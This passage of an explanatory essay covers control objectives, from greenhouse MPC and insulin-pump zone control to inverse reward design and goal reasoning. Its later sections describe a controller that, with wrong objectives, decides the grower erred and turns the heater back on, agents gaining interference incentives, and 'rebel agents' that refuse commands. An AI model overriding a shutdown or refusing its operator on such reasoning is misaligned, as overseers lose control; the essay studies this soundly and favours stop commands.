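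Σ (|y − y_s|²_Q + |u − u_s|²_R).

y is the predicted output, u is the control action, and y_s and u_s are their targets, which come from a separate economic calculation. Q and R set how much each kind of deviation counts, so even this type of tracker has weights, though they mostly affect how it approaches the target. Economic MPC replaces the distances from the targets with the running cost, such as the fuel bill minus the value of the growth.

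Suppose heating costs half as much during the twelve hours of night, it is always 8°C outside, and the crop responds only to the average temperature over the day. Heat loss is again proportional to the difference between indoors and outdoors. Holding 20°C costs 432 units a day. Holding 18°C by day and 22°C by night gives the same average for 408, about 6% less. An economic controller would find this saving, whereas a tracker set to 20°C would treat 18°C and 22°C as errors.

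The saving depends on the crop model. If warm nights make the plants grow tall and weak and the model omits this effect, the economic controller will damage them every night while its calculated cost stays low. The tracker can hold 20°C without a growth model, although whoever chose that temperature needed one.

Stability is also harder to prove with an economic cost. A tracking cost is zero at the set-point and positive everywhere else, so engineers can often prove that the system is approaching its target by showing that the cost steadily falls. An economic cost may be lowest when the system never settles, as with the warm nights. The economic version in *Model predictive control for tracking using artificial references* (2024) guarantees settling at a steady state only if the most economical operating point belongs to a specified set of steady states. It must also recompute that point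 whenever a cost parameter, such as a price, changes. Extensions of the method can handle costs that follow a regular cycle.

*Model Predictive Control for setpoint tracking* (2024) explains that a tracking controller whose stability proof assumes a constant set-point may lose that guarantee when the set-point changes. If the grower switches from 20°C to 26°C, for example, the heater may be unable to reach 26°C within the period the controller plans for, which leaves the controller without a valid plan. Adding an artificial reference, a temporary target within reach that the controller moves towards the real one, preserves the guarantee when the set-point changes.

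Skogestad doubted in 2000 that plants would adopt a single controller that optimises everything, even with much faster computers, because an accurate dynamic model costs so much to obtain. Researchers have since studied economic MPC widely, but the cost of the model is still a good reason to prefer layered control when set-points rarely need to change. Economic MPC is more attractive when the model is good and prices change faster than the upper layer can recalculate. Its objective can still become outdated if the grower changes crops and nobody updates the growth model.

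### Automated insulin delivery

Insulin pumps use both designs. In type 1 diabetes, the body destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated system measures glucose with a sensor under the skin, calculates a dose and delivers it through a pump. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which harms the body over years, while too much can quickly cause unconsciousness. The pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered.

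Clinicians usually want glucose to stay within a range, 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), but many controllers aim at a single value. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports that the first approved system, the MiniMed 670G of 2016, used a PID algorithm with a preset target such as 120 mg/dL, or a temporary target of 150. The review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes PID as transparent and robust, but notes that it can react to a meal only after glucose has moved.

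Zone MPC aims for a range rather than a single target, and makes no correction while it predicts that glucose will stay inside that range. With a zone of 80 to 140 mg/dL, it ignores a reading of 125 that a controller with a target of 110 would try to correct. Since sensors are noisy, many of those corrections are unnecessary.

Grosman, Dassau and colleagues (2010), in *Zone Model Predictive Control*, tested this approach on ten virtual adults in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts. Each ate three meals, containing 75, 75 and 50 grams of carbohydrate. The controller received correct meal information, information that was up to 40% wrong, or none. In all three cases, it kept glucose closer to normal than an optimised preset insulin schedule did. When the meal sizes were uncertain, announcing the meals helped only marginally. The researchers also conclude that zone control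 varies its doses less than set-point control does, without being made more sluggish. But they compared glucose levels only with those under the preset schedule, so the study doesn't show that a zone controls glucose better than a target.

A zone helps with random noise but can make a steady bias more dangerous. Suppose a sensor reads 15 mg/dL too high. A controller that holds its reading at 110 keeps true glucose at 95, which is safe. A zone controller that accepts any reading from 80 to 140 may leave true glucose anywhere from 65 to 125, and 65 is too low. The designer could raise the bottom of the zone, but would then give up some of its tolerance for noise.

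The limits of a zone can become outdated, just as a set-point can. A patent application by Doyle (2014), *Daily periodic target-zone modulation in the model predictive control problem*, uses a zone of 80 to 140 mg/dL by day and 110 to 220 mg/dL at night, with a two-hour transition. *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* describes a zone MPC retuned for pregnancy.

Zone control has worked outside simulators. *Application of Zone Model Predictive Control Artificial Pancreas During Extended Use* (Forlenza, Deshpande and colleagues, 2017) describes a randomised trial at home in which nineteen adults used a zone controller for two weeks and a sensor-augmented pump for another two, wearing their sensors and infusion sets for longer than usual. Their glucose was between 70 and 140 mg/dL for 48.1% of the time with the zone controller and 39.2% with the pump, according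 to HealthDay's *Good results for zone MPC-based artificial pancreas* (2017). The trial did not compare the zone controller with an automated single-target controller, so it is better evidence for automation than for zones.

Exercise is a harder test because it can lower glucose quickly. *Clinical Evaluation of an Automated Artificial Pancreas Using Zone-Model Predictive Control* describes a study of 12 adults that included exercise, nights and meals that nobody announced to the controller. To keep people safe, the researchers added a separate health monitoring system rather than relying on the zone alone. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a review of such systems, calls the monitoring system an additional safeguard.

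A trial by Pinsker and colleagues, sometimes taken as a verdict on single targets, compared MPC and PID controllers that both aimed at a single target. The 20 adults in the trial had glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 74.4% of the time with MPC and 63.7% with PID. MPC can pursue either a target or a zone, but it used a target here, so its advantage can't have come from using a zone. *An overview of advancements in closed-loop artificial pancreas system* also reports Steil's objection that the result does not extend to every PID algorithm. Bequette makes a similar point about both methods, which engineers can implement in very different ways.

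The largest body of evidence on single targets comes from everyday use. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* (Ware, Bergford and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 8,604 users of CamAPS FX, an app that adjusts insulin every 8 to 12 minutes. The app's default target is 105 mg/dL, but users can choose a target from 80 to 198 and set different ones for different times of day.

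| Target (mg/dL) | Mean glucose (mg/dL) | Average time between 70 and 180 | Median time below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–89 | 130 | 81% | 4.5% |
| 100–119 | 151 | 72% | 2.2% |
| 140–159 | 164 | 64% | 1.4% |
| 180–199 | 179 | 54% | 0.8% |

The controller usually didn't hold glucose at the lower targets, but users with higher targets had higher glucose and spent less time below 70. Guidelines recommend more than 70% of the time in range and less than 4% below it, and users with targets between 90 and 119 met both on average. Because users chose their own targets, some of the differences between rows may come from differences between the users rather than from the targets.

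The same target also gave different results at different ages. With targets between 100 and 119, young children spent 65% of the time in range, compared with 78% for people aged 66 and over. The children also spent more time below 70, so lowering their target would have increased both their time in range and their time below 70.

Some of the worst events had little to do with the choice of target. In more than 500,000 days of use, Ware and colleagues counted 11 cases of severe low glucose, seven of which appeared to follow excessive manual doses. They also counted 13 cases of ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin. Automatic control was not running in six of those cases, and four involved a failed infusion set. Using a zone instead of a single target would probably not have prevented these failures.

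Single targets remain common. Ware and colleagues list five commercial systems that let users choose among glucose targets. In *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics*, 61% of users had selected the lowest target available, 6.1 mmol/L (about 110 mg/dL). *Postprandial glucose management of people with insulin-treated diabetes* reports that guidelines now recommend automated delivery for most people with diabetes. But users of hybrid systems generally still have to take a dose before each meal, and glucose after meals may remain poorly controlled. Announcing a meal gives the controller information about its situation that neither a target nor a zone can provide.

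The effect of a target or a zone is hard to isolate by comparing commercial products. In *One-year evaluation of automated insulin delivery systems in adults*, for example, one of the four systems used a different sensor from the other three. None of these studies randomly assigned people to a target or a zone while keeping the rest of the system the same. The evidence supports using either, but the case for zones is stronger if the aim is to avoid unnecessary doses.

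### Matching the behaviour to the error

A designer can combine the two behaviours by working out the trade-offs in advance and giving the controller a few set-points and limits to follow while it runs. The right mix depends on which error is most likely.

| Source of error | Behaviour that copes better | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift | Point-tracking, if the best value of the held quantity stays nearly constant | A leaf set-point of 20°C is right under either glass. If no such quantity exists, optimising the cost directly can do better, provided the model is accurate. |
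| Stale objective | Point-tracking while a change is unlikely, and a compromise once it is likely enough | With 20°C and 26°C as candidates and squared loss, 23°C is better than 20°C once the probability passes 1/4. If an intermediate setting ruins the crop, picking the likelier target is better. |
| Sensor error | A zone for random noise, and a target well inside the safe range for a steady bias | A zone avoids needless corrections, while a central target leaves room for the reading to be wrong. Hedging between targets helps with neither. |
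| Context error | Neither | Both can respond correctly to the wrong situation. Extra information, such as a meal announcement, can help either one. |
| Omission | Multi-objective behaviour, or a second set-point if a control is free | A temperature target alone gives the controller no reason to keep the leaves dry. |

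## How can a system notice that its objective no longer fits, and what should it do then?

A target, a zone and a compromise all depend on someone choosing them well, and the grower gets no warning from any of them when her choice is out of date. Her controller could check for this by comparing present conditions with the ones she wrote the objective for, or by comparing outcomes with its own predictions.

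### Treating the objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how to estimate mathematically what a designer wants, using the reward she stated as evidence. That reward is good evidence for the situations she had in mind when she wrote it, but weak evidence for others.

In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps a robot takes on grass. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, w\* the weights that express what she wants, and M̃ the environment she had in mind. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals when a robot follows w̃ in M̃. The probability that she writes w̃ is then

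P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The product w\*·φ̃ is the true value of the robot's behaviour in her environment, so she is more likely to write a reward that works well there. The number β measures how good she is at choosing. With β = 1, a reward whose behaviour is worth one point more is about 2.7 times as likely, and with β = 0 she picks at random.

Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible intended reward:

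P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃) × P(w\*) / Z(w\*).

P(w\*) is the prior, the probability of w\* before anyone sees the stated reward. Z(w\*) adds up the exponential term over every reward the designer could have written. Calculating it exactly would mean planning with all of those rewards, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways. One uses a sample of rewards. The other treats the stated reward as if the designer had demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times.

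Suppose the designer tested the robot only on grass and dirt. It would behave the same in those tests whether the true penalty for crossing lava was 0 or 10, so the stated reward gives no evidence about which is right. If crossing saves 3 points and the probability that the penalty is 10 is p, crossing is worth 3 − 10p points on average, and the robot should go round when p is above 0.3. A robot that takes the stated reward literally will always cross, because that reward includes no penalty for lava.

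In their experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned for the worst case instead of the average. Their robot samples possible rewards, scores each route by its worst result across the sample, and picks the route with the highest score. At p = 0.1, a robot that averages would cross for an expected gain of 2. A worst-case robot goes round if at least one sampled reward includes the penalty, which happens 88% of the time with 20 independent samples.

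### Lavaland

The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid in which a robot should reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. Lava covered 5% of the test maps, and the researchers counted the runs in which the robot entered it. When the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, it reliably avoided lava using their method, whereas a robot that followed its stated objective literally drove through it.

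In another version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, the first sensor read lava as grass and the second read it as the target. A robot that took its reward literally could head straight for the lava if that reward relied on the second sensor. The inference method gives equal weight to a reward that relies on the first sensor, because both rewards would have produced the same behaviour in training. Worst-case planning then sends the robot to the place that both sensors read as the target.

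Air and leaf temperature diverge in the same way under the new glazing, and a worst-case controller would choose the 18°C compromise. If a shade screen cooled the leaves to air temperature, the controller could hold both at 20°C.

The researchers also tried a harder case, in which the designer forgets that lava exists and builds no feature for it. The robot received 50 numbers describing each cell. When the reward used those numbers directly, the method still steered the robot away from lava. When a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier could label lava as target. A greenhouse controller would similarly lose information if it labelled each night "normal" or "cold" and discarded the readings.

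This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold, the example Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give. The model also assumes that designers make independent errors, but a real designer may make the same kind of mistake every time.

Inverse reward design helps the grower with only some of the changes she faces. It infers what she wanted when she chose 20°C, so if she changes crops under the same glass, it will still infer that she wants 20°C. It also requires a record of the conditions she had in mind, which she could provide by noting the crop, the glass and the thermometer beside each set-point.

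### Inferring the purpose behind examples

People who struggle to write a reward function can often show a robot what they want. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) try to recover the purpose behind such demonstrations. Suppose someone packs a paintbrush for an art class, and next time the robot must choose between modelling clay, a dish scrubber and a toothbrush. The clay suits the class, but a robot that matches objects by appearance may pack the scrubber, and one that matches them by name may pack the toothbrush.

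GIFT describes to a language model what the person did and what an ordinary planner would have done in the same scene, such as take the shortest path. The model briefly summarizes the purpose that explains the difference, such as "pack art supplies". When new objects appear, a language model uses that summary to match each one to a familiar object with the same role or mark it as irrelevant. The robot can then score new clay as if it were a familiar paintbrush, without retraining.

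Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects. They measured how often the reward function picked the movement a person would prefer from a pair, counting ties as half, and simulated those preferences using rewards they had specified. GIFT improved on the next best method by 20% on the two harder tasks, packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7% on the two easier ones. In a trial of two of the tasks on a physical robot arm, GIFT used purposes inferred from demonstrations on that arm and correctly favoured packing the clay and storing an iPhone.

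The inferred purpose may still be wrong. "Set aside painting supplies" also explains the paintbrush, but it would exclude the clay. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may produce too broad or too narrow a purpose, and that GIFT neither calibrates its confidence nor abstains when uncertain. In the simulations, they repeated the matching ten times and used the most common answer. This hides a six-to-four split, which would have been a useful warning. Even ten identical answers wouldn't show that the purpose was right, because all ten depend on the same summary.

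Suppose a grower has always opened the vents on damp mornings, and then buys a dehumidifier. The machine can replace the vents if she opened them to keep the leaves dry, but not if she wanted fresh air for the plants. A controller that wrongly inferred she wanted dry leaves would keep the vents shut and log every morning as a success. Inverse reward design could retain both possible purposes, whereas GIFT selects one.

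### From a surprise to a new goal

The controller can also check its own predictions. *Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) reviews research on agents that can select and change their own goals while they run. In a simple model called goal-driven autonomy, the planner produces expectations along with each plan. The agent compares these expectations with what it observes, tries to explain any discrepancy, formulates a new goal if the explanation calls for one, and decides which of its goals to pursue first.

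For example, the greenhouse controller predicts overnight humidity of 70% but measures 90%. It infers that a pipe is leaking, formulates the goal of drying the greenhouse, and ranks that goal above saving fuel.

Aha's group, whose members included Matthew Molineaux and Matthew Klenk, built an early agent of this kind called ARTUE and later adapted it to control a small underwater vehicle. The vehicle had to survey an area and return, and during the survey the researchers simulated an unexpected surface vessel. The agent carried on if it detected only engine noise. If it also detected sonar pings, it inferred that the vessel was hostile, retreated to a safe point, and resumed the survey when the pings stopped. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all six trials in the water.

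The researchers had specified that pings called for a retreat, so the trials show that the agent could apply a rule at the right moment, but not that it could find a suitable goal for an event nobody had anticipated.

In a broader test, the group's air-combat agent fought 200 simulated contests between teams of four aircraft against a version of itself with every component simplified. It won 127 and lost 50. It also outperformed versions with only one component simplified, including one with simplified goal management. A failed prediction was the most common trigger for a new goal.

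Many surprises don't call for a new goal. In an example from *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics* (Roberts, Vattam and colleagues, 2014), currents push a vehicle off its expected path. The vehicle can continue, widen the range of positions it treats as normal, repair its plan, plan again from scratch, or postpone or replace the goal.

Widening the normal range can hide a problem. If the greenhouse controller lowered its setting for expected heating power, it would lose the only sign that its thermometer was drifting. It should therefore have an explanation for the drop in power before it changes the setting.

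### Changing one goal without breaking the others

A new goal may conflict with existing ones. *Synthesis Foundations for Online LTLf Goal Management* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that manages such conflicts. It uses temporal logic, a formal language for goals involving order and time, such as "air the house, then keep the vents shut until morning". The program keeps a prioritized list of goals and a strategy that achieves all of them however the environment responds.

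When someone adds a goal at a chosen rank, the program checks whether it can guarantee that goal together with every higher-ranked one. If it can't, it rejects the new goal. Otherwise, it adopts the goal and works down the rest of the list, keeping each lower goal it can still guarantee and dropping the others. Progress on existing goals still counts, so a controller that has already aired the house doesn't air it again.

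The rank of a new instruction can therefore decide whether the program keeps an outdated objective. If the grower adds "hold 26°C" below an existing "hold 20°C", the program rejects the new goal. If she puts it at the top, the program drops the old goal, but it may also drop a humidity limit that the vents can't meet at 26°C. She would need to know about either result. StateForge, the requirement tracker tested on language models, also removes replaced instructions, but it doesn't prove that the remaining ones can all be met together.

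De Giacomo and colleagues tested two versions of the method on a simulated vehicle that must visit places in sequence and may get a flat tyre. On an ordinary laptop, with an hour for each of six maps, the better version adopted 105 of 180 goals. It often ran out of memory, and in the worst case the computation grows doubly exponentially with the size of the goals. The method assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant. It also takes the choice and priority of goals as given, so it can carry out a change of objective but can't detect that one is needed.

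### Changes that leave no trace

The shop's call to postpone its order for seedlings changed none of the controller's readings. An alarm rule that depends only on those readings must therefore go off equally often with and without the change:

P(alarm | change) = P(alarm | no change).

If the rule gives a false alarm on 1% of days, it will flag the postponed order on 1% of days, by chance. No algorithm can improve on this without new information.

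*Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems* (Dusparic and Cardozo, 2021) distinguishes known unknowns, which a system has not met but has some means of handling, from unknown unknowns, which neither the system nor its designers foresaw. In an unforeseen situation, the system may lack the right sensor, or it may be unable to represent what it senses or classify it as relevant. For example, a greenhouse camera could photograph the label on a new crop every day, but the controller would not respond if it had no variable for the crop.

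Extra measurements let the system detect more changes, especially if their errors are independent, but no sensor in the greenhouse will detect the shop's call. A controller that asks questions only when a reading is unexpected will never ask about a change like this one, so it also needs to ask on a schedule, even when every reading looks normal.

### What to do while the objective is in doubt

Once a system has some reason to doubt its objective, it has to do something until the doubt is resolved.

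| Response | When it suits | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The difference is small or temporary | The objective is wrong and the harm builds up |
| Act cautiously | A safer option costs little | Every option is unfamiliar, or caution wastes a good opportunity |
| Preserve options | Nobody knows what the next task will be | People want a change that can't be undone |
| Ask | Someone can answer in time | Nobody is available, or the person doesn't know either |
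| Hand over | A person is ready to take control | The person needs longer to understand the situation than there is |
| Stop | The system has a safe state to stop in | Stopping causes the harm |

The choice also depends on how fast conditions change, as it did for Tileworld's bold and cautious agents.

*Preserving options.* *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) studies giving an agent an extra reward for staying able to do other tasks after the current one. The paper shows that the basic version of this reward usually creates an interference incentive, a reason to change the normal course of events for some purpose other than the current task. For example, the agent might take food away from a person.

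Suppose the grower is about to sell her seedlings, and four of ten equally likely future tasks require them. A controller that gets a point for each task still possible scores 10 if the sale falls through and 6 if it goes ahead, so it can score higher by keeping the loading door locked. A designer could remove this incentive by counting only tasks that would still be possible if the controller did nothing. But a heating controller that does nothing in January lets the plants freeze, so the designer would need a different baseline, such as normal heating.

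According to NeurIPS's meta-review of *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), some reviewers worried that the tests used only gridworlds with simple rewards and no chance events, but the response satisfied them. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) tested a related method in larger, more chaotic simulated worlds. It found that preserving an agent's ability to score well on a single randomly generated reward function was enough to avoid side effects across four tasks. This is encouraging because designers may not have to list the tasks people will want later.

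Asking for clarification helps most when the system is nearly indifferent between its options. In the lava example, a robot that learns the true penalty before choosing gains 3(1 − p) on average. At p = 0.3 that is 2.1, compared with 0 without the answer. At p = 0.01 the answer raises the average only from 2.9 to 2.97, so it isn't worth a long delay.

The system also has to ask a question that the person can answer usefully. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) describe a flight-booking assistant whose user forgot to say that she dislikes overnight flights. The assistant picked the right flight in training, so she had no reason to correct it. Their program would ask her to choose between two reward functions, one that would make the assistant buy a cheap overnight flight and one that would make it buy a more expensive daytime flight. Her choice reveals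 the missing preference, even though neither flight is her favourite.

In simulations, even randomly chosen small questions led to better decisions than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. Questions chosen to be informative did better still. But the simulated users made the kind of errors the method assumes, and real people may make different ones.

Asking a person and handing over control both require someone to be available. Aha notes that underwater vehicles may be out of contact with their operators for weeks. Even a quick connection can come too late, as it did in the Cruise crash.

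A heater, an aircraft and an insulin pump can all do harm by switching off. Suppose the greenhouse is at 20°C, it is −5°C outside, and without heating the gap between the two temperatures shrinks by a fifth every hour. If the controller stops heating at 10 p.m., the greenhouse reaches freezing soon after 5 a.m. In Aha's account of disaster-relief vehicles, an aircraft's fallback is to land, which still requires working controls and a suitable site.

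A designer therefore has to choose a safe fallback for each system in advance. For the greenhouse, that might mean holding 12°C and sounding an alarm. The fallback is itself an objective, and it can go out of date if the grower switches to a crop that can't survive at 12°C.

### Doubt as a reason to accept correction

Uncertainty about the objective can give a system a reason to let people overrule it. Suppose the controller can take an action worth either 10 or −10 to the grower, and it puts the chance of 10 at 60%. Acting is worth 2 on average, and not acting is worth 0. If the controller proposes the action and she blocks it whenever it would do harm, the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. A controller that pursues what she wants therefore does better by letting her decide. If it were certain that the action was worth 10, letting her decide could not improve the result.

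The system can benefit from letting her decide even if she sometimes makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, letting her decide is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting alone as long as e is below 0.4. The system would also have no reason to wait if the delay lost more value than her decision added.

The reason can also disappear if the objectives the system considers don't include the true one. Suppose the grower switches off the heater because an engineer is about to work on it. If the controller considers only objectives about plant growth, they may all favour heating on a cold night. It will then calculate that she has almost certainly made a mistake and that turning the heater back on serves her better.

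More evidence can make this worse. Suppose the controller starts with even odds on two objectives, both wrong, and each night's records are twice as likely under the first as under the second. After ten nights, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the first. The controller then assigns little probability to the alternative and has little reason to defer, even though its objective is still wrong.

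Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that inverse reward design can't be expected to work well unless its prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If a Lavaland robot described terrain only by amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what the designer wanted, and the robot could be uncertain among thousands of rewards that were all wrong.

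A designer can guard against this by requiring the system to obey a stop command regardless of its calculations. This rule still works when every objective the system is considering is wrong, but it gives power to anyone who can issue the command.

### Who may change the goal

Aha says that most goal-reasoning agents follow their operator's commands and consider other objectives only in a fully autonomous mode, for example when they can't reach the operator. Even then, the operator's intent limits which objectives they may choose. He calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained" and says people need guarantees that such agents will act correctly with and without supervision. Those guarantees are hard to give because nobody can predict every situation an agent will face.

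Dusparic and Cardozo suggest that a goal's specification could state whether the system may modify the goal. When a goal becomes unreachable, the system would have to recognise this, then judge whether a partial result is better than failure. It could then adopt a substitute, or report which states it can reach and let a person choose. If the greenhouse heater can reach only 23°C and the grower has asked for 26°C, the thermometer readings don't show whether 23°C is nearly as good or useless. The grower may know, so it is safer for the controller to report the limit than to choose a substitute for her.

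More people can be allowed to put a system into a safe state than to change its objective. Anyone working in the greenhouse could be allowed to press a button that starts the 12°C fallback, while only the grower could change the target to 26°C. A technician could recalibrate the thermometer but not change either setting. The controller could have standing permission to make a few temporary changes to its goal, such as drying the greenhouse after a leak, as long as it then returns to the old goal, as the underwater vehicle did.

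Aha also sees a use for what he calls rebel agents, which can object to a command or refuse it. An agent might do this because it has information that its operator lacks, or because it recognises that someone is in danger. But an agent that can refuse a bad command can also refuse a good one because of a faulty sensor or a missing objective. Objecting is less risky than refusing. If the grower types 62°C instead of 26°C, the controller can hold its current temperature and ask her to confirm the change.
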